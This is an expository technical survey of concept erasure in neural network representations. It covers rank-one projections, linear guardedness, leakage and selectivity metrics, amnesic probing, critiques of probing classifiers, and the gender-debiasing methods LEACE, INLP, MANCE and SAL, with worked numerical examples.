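# Concept erasure from neural representations: which directions to edit, and whether to confine the edits to a few of them

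## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Concept erasure removes one kind of information from a neural network's internal vectors while keeping the rest usable. A company might want a text classifier that sorts job applicants without access to their gender, or a hospital might want to share image data that support one diagnosis without revealing anything about earlier treatment. Most methods move the vectors in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they differ chiefly in which directions they use. Researchers disagree about which directions do the least damage. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) add the hypothesis that an edit should keep to the comparatively few directions along which natural data vary.

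### Representations, concepts and probes

Occupational biographies are a standard test case. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). They inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns, as a binary label, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text after the opening sentence. The classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. For example, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used only which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly.

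Deleting first names and gendered pronouns narrowed these gaps but did not close them. On a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where chance is 50%, a newly trained classifier using word occurrence still guessed gender correctly from the scrubbed biographies 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network did so 68.2% of the time. Too many ordinary words correlate with gender to delete them all, which is why researchers are interested in editing what the network computes from the text.

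A language model such as BERT turns a biography into a vector x of d numbers at each of its layers, called a representation. In the models that Avitan and colleagues edited, d ranges from 768 to 5,376. The target concept here is gender, a label z that equals 1 for women and 0 for men. Occupation is a control concept, a label y that should remain readable after the edit. A probe is a classifier trained on representations to test whether a concept can be read from them, and a linear probe does so with a score w·x + b. Leakage is how far a newly trained probe's accuracy in predicting z exceeds the majority-class rate after the edit. Selectivity, which some papers call surgicality, is how little the edit harms everything else.

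### Why people erase concepts

The oldest motive for erasing a concept is fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, split a trained classifier into an encoder and a final linear layer, put an eraser between the two, and retrained only the final layer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, erased gender from BERT's last-layer representations of the biographies. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap in correct recognition rates (a root mean square over occupations) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. An eraser can therefore prevent linear probes from detecting gender and still leave much of the unequal treatment within occupations.

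Interpretability researchers erase concepts for a different reason, to test whether a model uses a property, because a probe can only show that the model encodes it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. A linear probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common class, but erasing that property barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech tags cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%, but this erasure deleted 585 directions, and deleting 585 random ones already reduced accuracy to 56.5%. Deleting so many directions makes the causal test hard to interpret, which is one reason to want narrow edits.

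In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing a single direction for negation at BERT's eleventh layer shrank the distances between minimally different sentences by about a tenth, while random erasure of matched energy had almost no effect. Such results are limited because most erasers act at one fixed representation and apply one direction computed from a whole dataset. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also cautions that successful linear removal does not by itself prove that the model has stopped relying on the concept.

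The remaining motive is to remove content or knowledge that nobody should be able to extract. Work on image generators, such as *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), targets nudity, Van Gogh's style and various objects. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share chest X-ray representations for detecting a collapsed lung but want to hide whether the patient had a chest tube.

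### Variance, whitening and projection

Let μ be the average representation over a dataset. The covariance matrix is

Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ],

a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. For any unit vector a, the variance of the data along a is aᵀΣa. The principal components e₁, e₂, … are the unit eigenvectors of Σ, in order of decreasing variance: e₁ is the direction of greatest variance, e₂ the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to e₁, and so on. Write sᵢ for the variance along eᵢ.

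Whitening replaces x by Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). In the coordinates given by the principal components it divides the i-th coordinate by √sᵢ, so a direction with variance 100 shrinks tenfold, a direction with variance 0.01 grows tenfold, and all end up with variance 1. (Where some direction has no variance at all, the pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)

A projection is a linear map that gives the same result whether you apply it once or twice. The familiar kind, orthogonal projection, removes the direction a from a vector x by subtracting a(a·x)/(a·a).

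### The rank-one edit

Many linear erasers amount to one edit, or to several in a row, of the form

x′ = x − u [v·(x − μ)] / (v·u).

Each representation moves along the removal direction u, and the readout direction v determines how far. Two biographies with the same value of v·(x − μ) move by the same amount. Because the formula divides by v·u, the lengths of u and v don't matter, and the only requirement is that v·u is not zero. After the edit, v·(x′ − μ) = 0 for every x, so all the edited representations lie in the hyperplane through μ perpendicular to v.

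The vector u, which spans the kernel of the projection, determines what the edit destroys, even though the edit uses v to read the representation. The projection maps any two representations that differ by a multiple of u to the same point, so no later computation can distinguish them. The vector v determines only the projection's range, which is the hyperplane on which the edited representations lie.

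When u and v are parallel, the projection is orthogonal and moves each point to the nearest point on the hyperplane. Otherwise it is oblique. Belrose and colleagues give a small example of why an oblique projection can be useful. Let x₁ and z be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. The class means differ only in the second coordinate, so u = (0, 1). The orthogonal edit uses v = (0, 1), and the oblique edit uses v = (−1, 1).

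| x | z | After the orthogonal edit | After the oblique edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits erase z by merging each point with one that has the opposite label. But the displacement, the mean squared distance between original and edited vectors, is 2 for the orthogonal edit and 1 for the oblique one. The oblique edit uses the correlation between the coordinates to rebuild the part of x₂ that is unrelated to z.

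*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proved that all projections with the same kernel yield identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited vectors without regularisation and with a loss that has a unique minimum. The choice of v then makes no difference. It matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, or when the retraining includes a penalty on large weights.

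For a concept with more than two values one direction is generally too few. The rank-k version collects k removal directions in a d × k matrix U and k readout directions in a matrix V, with VᵀU invertible:

x′ = x − U (VᵀU)⁻¹ Vᵀ(x − μ).

With 18 part-of-speech tags, for instance, Belrose and colleagues needed to remove 17 dimensions (k = 17), whereas 20 rounds of the older iterative method had removed 360.

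### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Null It Out*, counted z as erased when no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than a guess of the majority class. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, restated this criterion using cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues extended it to every convex loss. Under their definition, a representation is linearly guarded when no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They proved that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. For two classes, the condition is δ = 0, where δ is the vector from the men's mean to the women's.

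Suppose the two means coincide. A probe's average score w·x + b over each group is the score of that group's mean, so women and men have the same average score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality), so giving everybody that one score is at least as good as using the probe. Conversely, suppose the difference between the means, δ, is not zero. At the best constant guess under cross-entropy, where w = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)δ, where π is the share of women. A small step of w along δ therefore gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

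A linear classifier can still be accurate when linear guardedness holds. Suppose every member of one class sits at 0 on a line, while nine tenths of an equally large second class sit at 1 and the last tenth at −9. Both means are 0, so linear guardedness holds and logistic regression learns nothing, but the linear rule "above one half means second class" is right 95% of the time (own calculation). He and colleagues make the same point about rankings, and add that an eraser guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. Equal means over all biographies also do not imply equal means among the nurses alone.

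What does the condition require of a rank-one edit? The edit turns the mean difference into

δ′ = δ − u (v·δ)/(v·u).

This is zero if and only if δ is a multiple of u, whichever permissible v is used (own calculation, a special case of a theorem of Belrose and colleagues). For a two-valued concept, linear guardedness therefore determines the direction of u but allows any permissible v. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) takes the simplest option, u = v = δ. LEACE uses the v that minimises displacement. An edit along the weight vector of a trained probe does not in general satisfy the condition, because that vector need not be parallel to δ, so *Null It Out* has to train one probe after another.

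### Editing activations and editing weights

The methods described so far edit activations. They leave the network's parameters unchanged and modify x each time the network runs. *ActErase* (2026) does this in image generators without any training. Other methods change the parameters instead. The procedure in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* finds the units that respond differently to a prompt with the concept than to an empty prompt, then trains only those units. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) concerns the matrices through which a text prompt influences the image. In a toy experiment in that paper, halving those weights hardly affected the generation of a cat, while a small rotation clearly changed it.

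Editing activations can be equivalent to editing weights. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix A, then applying the rank-one edit to x first gives the same output as replacing A by A(I − uvᵀ/(v·u)) and adjusting the bias (own calculation). The equivalence holds only if every layer that takes x as input receives the same change. In a transformer, a bypass also carries x past each layer, so changing one matrix leaves an unedited copy of x available to later layers. Evidence that a direction works well for editing activations therefore doesn't necessarily apply to editing weights.

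### The choices in an edit

The designer of an edit first chooses the signal, which is the evidence about z that the edit should remove. The signal can be the mean difference, the weights of a linear probe or, as in MANCE, the gradient of a nonlinear probe. If the goal is linear guardedness, the signal determines the direction u. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose u.

Weighting is how much the readout relies on high-variance directions relative to low-variance ones. The family v = Σ^(−p)δ sets this by multiplying the i-th principal coordinate of δ by sᵢ^(−p). With p = 0 the readout is the mean difference, and a larger p shifts it towards directions in which the data hardly vary.

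A designer may also confine the update to a subspace. If all representations move only within one fixed subspace, the class means do too, and any part of δ outside it remains (own calculation). The update then cannot achieve linear guardedness unless the subspace contains δ. MANCE estimates a different subspace around every representation, so this argument does not apply to it directly. Experiments are needed to show whether confinement improves selectivity enough to justify any concept information left behind.

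The last choice is the step size. If u is parallel to δ, multiplying the rank-one update by a factor λ between 0 and 1 leaves a mean difference of (1 − λ)δ (own calculation). MANCE takes many short steps and caps each one at a fraction of the average distance from a representation to its natural neighbours.

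## How erasure and selectivity are measured

To compare two edits, researchers need to measure both how much of the target concept survives and how much the edit damages everything else. They can't read either quantity directly from the vectors, so they train new classifiers, pick control concepts, or run the rest of the network on the edited vectors, but each of these methods can make a poor edit look good.

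### Leakage

In symbols, leakage is

D_S = S − S_floor,

where S is the newly trained probe's accuracy on test data and S_floor is the majority-class rate. The figure depends heavily on the kind of probe. Avitan and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the biographies in 13 language models, which leaves a linear probe nothing to learn from the class means. A small neural network still guessed gender correctly 74.3% of the time on average, compared with a majority rate of 53.9%, so the nonlinear leakage was 20.4 points.

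A nonlinear probe can also miss information. The test probe in these experiments, which has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, is weaker than the probe that supplies MANCE's gradients, which has 512 hidden units and trains for 800. On Gemma-3-12B, the test probe detected no gender information after LEACE (53.9%), but when Avitan and colleagues removed further directions from the same vectors, a new probe reached 60.6%. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the earlier probe must have missed some. Apart from sampling noise, measured leakage is a lower bound on what a better probe would find.

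The test sets are small enough for sampling noise to matter. Avitan and colleagues count a concept as erased to chance when leakage is within half a point of zero, which is 12 of their 2,400 test texts. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, they test on 300 images, so half a point is less than two images. They also appear to choose the best of up to 60 rounds of an iterative eraser using the same test data on which they report results. Because each round's measurement is noisy, this lowers the reported leakage.

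Rare attributes cause a different problem. If 2% of people have some attribute, the constant guess "no" is right 98% of the time, so even an unedited representation that reveals the attribute perfectly has a leakage of only 2 points. For a probe that recognises a share t of the people with the attribute and wrongly flags a share f of the others,

D_S = πt − (1 − π)f,

where π is the prevalence (own calculation). At 2% prevalence, leakage is positive only if t is more than 49 times f. Take a probe with t = 90% and f = 5%. Its accuracy is 94.9%, which is 3.1 points below the majority rate, yet a person it flags has the attribute with probability 27% instead of 2% (own calculation). A probe trained for accuracy will often just answer "no" for everybody, and its leakage is then exactly zero. With a damage limit of three points, Avitan and colleagues report zero leakage for baldness under every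 eraser they compare. If few of the celebrities are bald, that tells us very little.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, partly solves this problem. Every constant guess scores 50%, and the probe just described scores 92.5%. But this includes a probe that always answers "no", so the experimenter must also adjust the probe's threshold or give the rare class more weight in training. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, and it is 50% when the score ranks neither group above the other. Both measures are unreliable on a tiny test set, since 2% of 300 images is only six.

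### Accuracy on control concepts

The usual measure of selectivity is the change in accuracy on a control concept,

ΔY = Y_edit − Y_clean,

where a negative value means damage. An experimenter who trains a new control probe on the edited vectors learns what a new user could still extract, while one who keeps the old probe learns what happens to software already in use. The difference matters for comparing directions: by the result of Holstege and colleagues, a linear probe retrained without regularisation cannot show whether one readout direction v is better than another.

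Control accuracy also can't reveal damage if, before erasure, the probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. In one set of experiments, Avitan and colleagues erased the safety of chatbot replies and used their helpfulness as the control concept. After the strongest version of MANCE, helpfulness accuracy was the same to a tenth of a point (two or three texts in 2,400) in 10 of 13 models. Such stability would be surprising if the probe were using information in the vectors, and much less surprising if it gave nearly every text the same answer. Rarity has the same effect here as it has on leakage. If a control attribute occurs in 2% of images, destroying it completely lowers accuracy by at most two points.

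For each CelebA attribute, Avitan and colleagues use two sets of five controls, those most and least correlated with the target. They argue that an eraser that destroyed the whole representation would pass the test with the least correlated controls. That is true only if those controls are rare, because destroying the representation reduces every control probe's accuracy to the majority rate. Averaging over five controls can also hide damage to one of them, since a five-point loss on one control lowers the average by only one point if the others don't change.

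These measurements cover only concepts that someone has labeled. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, added a broader check. They used LEACE to erase the source or language of documents from text embeddings, then tested the edited embeddings on a standard retrieval benchmark that they had not used to fit the eraser. Performance on the benchmark did not fall, and it rose on the tasks they wanted to improve. In one multilingual search, the share of queries that ranked the right document first rose from 18% to 83%. They also caution that the projection can change the geometry of the remaining content, which may introduce a new bias into similarities between documents.

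### What correlation rules out

When two concepts are correlated, erasing one unavoidably does some damage to the other. Suppose 45 of 50 women are nurses and 5 are surgeons, while 5 of 50 men are nurses and 45 are surgeons. The correlation between gender and occupation is r = 0.8. If the edited representations are statistically independent of gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If it labels 25 people in each group as nurses, it misses at least 20 of the female nurses and mislabels at least 20 of the male surgeons, so it classifies at most 60 of the 100 people correctly.

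Choosing a number other than 25 doesn't help. Let a be the share that the classifier calls nurses, and let q₁ = (1 + r)/2 and q₀ = (1 − r)/2 be the true shares among women and men. The error rate is at least |q₁ − a| among women and |q₀ − a| among men, so overall

error ≥ ½(|q₁ − a| + |q₀ − a|) ≥ ½(q₁ − q₀) = r/2.

If two balanced binary concepts have correlation r, a representation independent of the target concept can predict the control concept with accuracy at most 1 − r/2 (own calculation).

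An eraser may also leave some leakage. Let ℓ be the leakage under the best possible probe. The classifier's nurse rates for women and men can then differ by at most 2ℓ, because its own output would otherwise reveal more about gender than ℓ allows. The same steps give

control error + ℓ ≥ r/2

At r = 0.8, an eraser that limits the control error to 5 points must leave at least 35 points of leakage (own calculation). The CelebA attribute "Male" has a correlation of 0.80 with wearing lipstick. Avitan and colleagues report that the strongest version of MANCE left 37.3 points of leakage on "Male" with the most correlated controls and a damage limit of either three or five points. This result is in line with the bound, although the bound does not apply exactly because the attributes are not balanced and the damage is averaged over five controls.

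Equal class means are a weaker condition than independence and don't limit the control concept in this way. For example, the 45 female nurses could be at +1 on a line, the 5 female surgeons at −9, the 45 male surgeons at −1 and the 5 male nurses at +9. Both gender means are then zero, so linear guardedness holds, but the sign of each person's position reveals their occupation, because all nurses are positive and all surgeons are negative. Predicting female for positive positions and male for negative ones also gives the correct gender for 90 of the 100 people (own calculation).

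### Damage budgets and coverage

An eraser can usually lower leakage by destroying more. Avitan and colleagues therefore compare methods under a fixed budget for control damage. They define

D_Y = max(0, −ΔY),

so that an improvement in control accuracy counts as no damage, and they accept an edit under a budget of b points if D_Y ≤ b, for b equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10. An iterative eraser produces a series of edits, and they report whichever acceptable one has leakage closest to zero.

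Some erasers have no acceptable edit in some settings, where a setting is one combination of model, target concept and controls. Coverage is the number of settings with at least one acceptable edit. The mean leakage includes only those settings, so an eraser with low coverage can look excellent. Suppose an eraser reaches zero leakage in 13 of 39 settings and exceeds the budget in the other 26. Its mean leakage is zero. But a user who keeps to the budget must leave the other 26 unedited, and if their leakage is 20 points each, the mean over all 39 is 26 × 20/39 = 13.3 points (own calculation). Avitan and colleagues report zero leakage in 13 of 39 settings for the nonlinear eraser Obliviator, although another table in the same paper has it within budget in all 39, with a mean leakage of 4.3 points.

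LEACE produces one edit per attribute, so its leakage on a given attribute is the same under every budget, and its mean leakage changes only with which attributes the budget covers. With the most correlated CelebA controls, its mean leakage was 3.9 points under the one-point budget, which covered 20 attributes, and 6.4 points under the five-point budget, which covered all 40. Two methods are therefore comparable only on the settings that both cover, or if each uncovered setting is counted at its unedited leakage.

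### Displacement and the behaviour of later layers

Displacement, E‖x′ − x‖², requires no probe and no control labels. For a rank-one edit it equals

‖u‖² (vᵀΣv) / (v·u)²

My calculation reproduces the values 2 and 1 in the coin-flip example. Fan and colleagues describe LEACE's task as finding the matrix P that minimizes E‖Px − x‖², subject to Px being uncorrelated with the target concept.

Doubling all the vectors quadruples the displacement, so a comparison between models should at least divide it by the total variance. A more serious weakness is that displacement weights all directions equally. A small change along a direction that later layers use may do a lot of harm, while even a large change does none if later layers don't use that direction.

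To find out which directions matter, one can leave the later layers unmodified and run them on the edited vectors, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. Besides word-prediction accuracy, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/p′(w)],

where p and p′ are the probabilities of each word w before and after the edit. It registers changes in the whole distribution, including changes that leave the top word in place. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags gave a divergence of 3.21, erasing named-entity labels 1.24, and erasing the beginnings of phrases 0.01.

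Some changes in behaviour are intended, however. If a model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", successfully erasing gender should change that choice. The divergence therefore includes both intended effects and side effects, unless the test texts are unrelated to the target concept. It also can't be computed when the eraser changes the number of dimensions, which Avitan and colleagues give as a practical drawback of Obliviator.

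An edit can lower a probe's accuracy on a concept that later layers can still use. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an undated project page, describes a test on images with three independent concepts (layout, shape and stroke). Removing one direction with INLP, the iterative method from *Null It Out*, lowered probe accuracy, but the network still classified the images well. The page attributes this to redundant copies of the concept inside the network. For layout and shape, a simpler explanation is incomplete erasure, because each has three values and removing one direction is generally not enough to erase a three-valued concept.

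### Controls from amnesic probing

Deleting any directions damages a representation, so Elazar and colleagues compared each INLP erasure with the deletion of an equal number of random directions. If random deletion hurts word prediction as much as targeted deletion, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the erased property.

Their other control tests selectivity. They append a 32-dimensional code for the erased property's true value to each edited vector, then fine-tune the final prediction layer with the rest of the network frozen. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which was about 94 before any edit.

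| Erased property | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal | After erasure, with true labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of phrases | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |

The evidence is clearest for coarse part of speech, where targeted deletion lowered accuracy by about 32 points and random deletion by about 4. It is less clear for grammatical dependencies, where random deletion was nearly as destructive as targeted deletion and providing the true labels restored only part of the accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on masked words, INLP removed a nominal 820 directions for dependencies, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, and both targeted and random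 deletion left an accuracy of 4.67%.

Both controls can make an erasure method look better than it is in some respects. A random direction has only average variance, while a concept may lie along a direction with far more. In a 768-dimensional space where one direction has variance 100 and the others have variance 1, deleting a random direction removes a variance of 1.13 on average, while deleting the high-variance direction removes 100 (own calculation). Random erasure of matched energy, as in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, is the fairer comparison.

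The labels and fine-tuning added in the selectivity control improve word prediction by three to four points even without an erasure. Some damage may therefore remain even when performance returns to 94%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may also have removed unrelated properties that the added labels compensate for.

### The case against probes

Nearly all of these measures use probes, and so do many erasers. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that a probe is a poor stand-in for a concept even under ideal conditions. They assume that the features that change with the concept and the features for the main task occupy separate coordinates, and that the concept's features alone can predict it perfectly. Even then, a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest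 training point, will use the task features if they help classify the points nearest the boundary.

An example with four people shows this. Let the first coordinate encode gender and the second occupation, with two women at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Occupation is uncorrelated with gender, and the first coordinate alone separates women from men with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally raises the margin to 1.41, so training produces a probe with equal weights. INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1). This moves the people at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, which erases their occupation, and moves the other two to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where their gender is still readable (own calculation). Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections cannot undo this mixing, and that enough of them can shrink every vector to zero.

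The mean difference in this example is (4, 0), the pure gender direction, so an eraser built on class means would avoid the error. This would not hold in general, because if gender and occupation were correlated, the mean difference would also have an occupation component.

To test their argument on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues proposed a sanity check. They trained a classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept, so that it had no reason to use the concept, then froze it and applied INLP. A good erasure method should not affect such a classifier. In one experiment, the task was to detect number words in synthetic sentences and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation between the task and the concept, and fell sooner when the correlation was higher. They found a similar decline on three real datasets, where they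 erased negation words from a model that detects contradictions, and the author's gender or race from models that classify tweets.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic experiment with labels that agreed on 80% of examples, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when task accuracy began to drop. The shift was larger than before the erasure, so INLP had made a clean classifier depend on the concept. This directly challenges amnesic probing, which takes a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model was using the property. The random-direction control does not detect this error because random directions rarely align with the task features.

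Kumar and colleagues recommend checking what the final classifier relies on. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the examples that go against the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the main classifier and an opposing probe together. On the contradiction task, probe accuracy stopped falling at roughly the level that the correlation between the labels would predict. They point out that even perfect removal of the concept's own features would leave accuracy at that level, because the task features also predict the concept.

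A representation that contained only occupation would pass the standard of Kumar and colleagues but fail the leakage standard, because occupation reveals the gender of 90 of the 100 nurses and surgeons above. The right standard depends on the purpose of erasure. Hiding gender from other people requires the leakage standard, while finding out whether a model uses gender itself requires the standard of Kumar and colleagues.

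### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) defended causal probing, the practice of editing a property inside a model to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They object that critics of the method tested only linear removal. They also object that the critics asked whether fine-tuning could teach a model to use the property again, when the relevant question is whether the model already uses it. This second objection applies only partly to Kumar and colleagues, who kept their classifier frozen in the main INLP experiments.

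The alternative that Canby and colleagues propose also relies on probes, but in a different way. They train validation probes on unedited representations, using separate data from the probes that guide the edit, and do not retrain them afterwards. Let p′ be the validation probe's probabilities for the k values of the target concept after the edit, and let q and q′ be its probabilities for a control concept before and after. The distance between two distributions is the total variation, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. For an edit that removes a concept, they define

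completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · TV(p′, uniform),

selectivity = 1 − TV(q′, q)/m, with m = max(1 − min q, max q).

The divisor m is the largest possible change, so both scores run from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness C and average selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either average is low. For example, an edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, but if the validation probe gives the true value of a binary concept a probability of 95%, the edit's completeness is 0.10 and its reliability is 0.18 (own calculation).

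The word "selectivity" has another meaning in the literature on probes. Canby and colleagues note that Hewitt and Liang (2019) use it for the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real property and its accuracy on a nonsense one. Predicting the nonsense property is a control task that checks whether a probe succeeds only because it is powerful enough to learn arbitrary labels. It does not measure the damage done by an edit.

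Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy". The target concept was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the control concept was whether the noun just before the gap was singular or plural. They compared INLP and another linear removal method with four counterfactual methods, which change singular to plural or the reverse. No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in the early and middle layers, and linear edits were more reliable in the later layers. The removal methods were far less reliable than the counterfactual ones. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's behaviour more.

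Every method traded completeness against selectivity, consistent with the warning in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that a more powerful edit may cause more collateral damage. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It reported perfect completeness for a new method, HDMI, which also had the best reliability in most tests.

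Removal methods may score poorly partly because of how completeness is defined. For example, after an edit, the fixed probe might be 90% confident in "singular" for half the sentences and 90% confident in "plural" for the other half, regardless of which is correct. The probe's output would then contain no information about the target concept, but completeness would be only 0.2 (own calculation), because the score is higher when the probe is less confident. With a newly trained probe, the edit would not score worse because of the fixed probe's confidence.

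Canby and colleagues address Kumar and colleagues' objection by training the validation probes on a subsample in which the two properties are independent. This prevents the probes from relying on a correlation between the labels, but it does not guarantee that they use only the intended concept. In the earlier example, gender and occupation are uncorrelated among the four people, but the maximum-margin probe still gives them equal weight.

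## Orthogonal projections: principal components, mean differences and classifier weights

The oldest erasers are orthogonal projections, which require choosing only one direction, a unit vector a. The displacement is then aᵀΣa, the variance of the data along a, so it is smallest when a is a direction along which the data hardly vary. But the class means coincide after the edit only if a is parallel to δ, the difference between them before the edit.

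### Principal components of what?

Several erasers delete principal components, which they compute from differences between paired words, the whole dataset, or the covariance between representations and labels, depending on the method.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and computed the principal components of the differences between their word2vec vectors. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, here of 300 numbers learned from Google News. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have several senses (one can "man" a station). Even so, the first component, which they called the gender direction, explained most of the variance in the differences, far more than the first component of ten random vectors does.

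This calculation does not subtract the average difference first. Suppose two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first component is then (1, 0), the direction the two differences share. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first component would be (0, 1), the direction in which they vary (own calculation).

The edit has two steps. Neutralising deletes the gender component from every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescales the vector to length 1. Equalising makes the two words in a pair such as grandmother–grandfather identical except for opposite gender components, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to she–he and showed each one to ten crowd workers. After the edit, the share of analogies that at least half of the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to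 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

These tests mostly measure how words relate to *she* and *he*, which the edit changes by design. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the edit largely hides the bias, because one can still recover gender from the distances between neutralised words. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that gender remained recoverable when they deleted the differences of the same ten pairs from GloVe, another set of word vectors. A linear classifier still distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after they deleted ten directions found by INLP.

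Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) reported an even weaker effect in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Deleting the first k components of the differences, for k from 1 to 10, did not significantly change accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 80.7%, because ten components of ten independent differences span the same subspace as the differences themselves (own calculation). One possible explanation is that the later experiment centred the differences, which would have left the shared direction in place.

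Both experiments labelled words by their position along the he–she direction, using the 7,500 words farthest towards each end as the two groups. These labels remain readable after he–she and nine similar directions are deleted because a word's position along he–she correlates with its position along other directions. If the vocabulary is roughly normally distributed and a is the he–she direction, the mean difference between the two groups is proportional to Σa rather than a, where Σ is the vocabulary's covariance matrix (own calculation). Deleting a alone therefore removes that difference only if a is a principal component of the whole vocabulary.

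The principal components of the whole dataset are computed without labels. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, point out that principal component analysis therefore reduces the number of dimensions without removing the information one wants to protect. Deleting the top component erases a binary concept only if that component is parallel to δ. This can happen, for instance, when the variance within the classes is the same in every direction, because then only the gap between the classes makes one direction stand out (own calculation).

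The two directions usually differ. Suppose Σ = diag(9, 1), so the variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and two equally large classes have a mean difference of δ = (2, 1). Deleting the top component, (1, 0), causes a displacement of 9 out of a total variance of 10, but leaves a mean difference of (0, 1). If each class is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, the accuracy of the best linear probe falls only from 77% to 72% (own calculation). The deleted coordinate contained four fifths of the squared mean difference, but it was so noisy that it had added little to the probe's accuracy.

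Shao and colleagues instead decompose the covariance between representations and labels. Their method, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), computes the matrix

Ω = E[(x − μ)(z − E[z])ᵀ],

where z is a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions along which x covaries most strongly with the labels, and SAL deletes the first k of them. With two classes, both columns of Ω are multiples of δ, so the only direction with a nonzero singular value is the mean difference (own calculation). With more classes, these directions span all the differences between class means. (Others decompose the difference between the classes' covariance matrices, which becomes relevant once the means are equal.)

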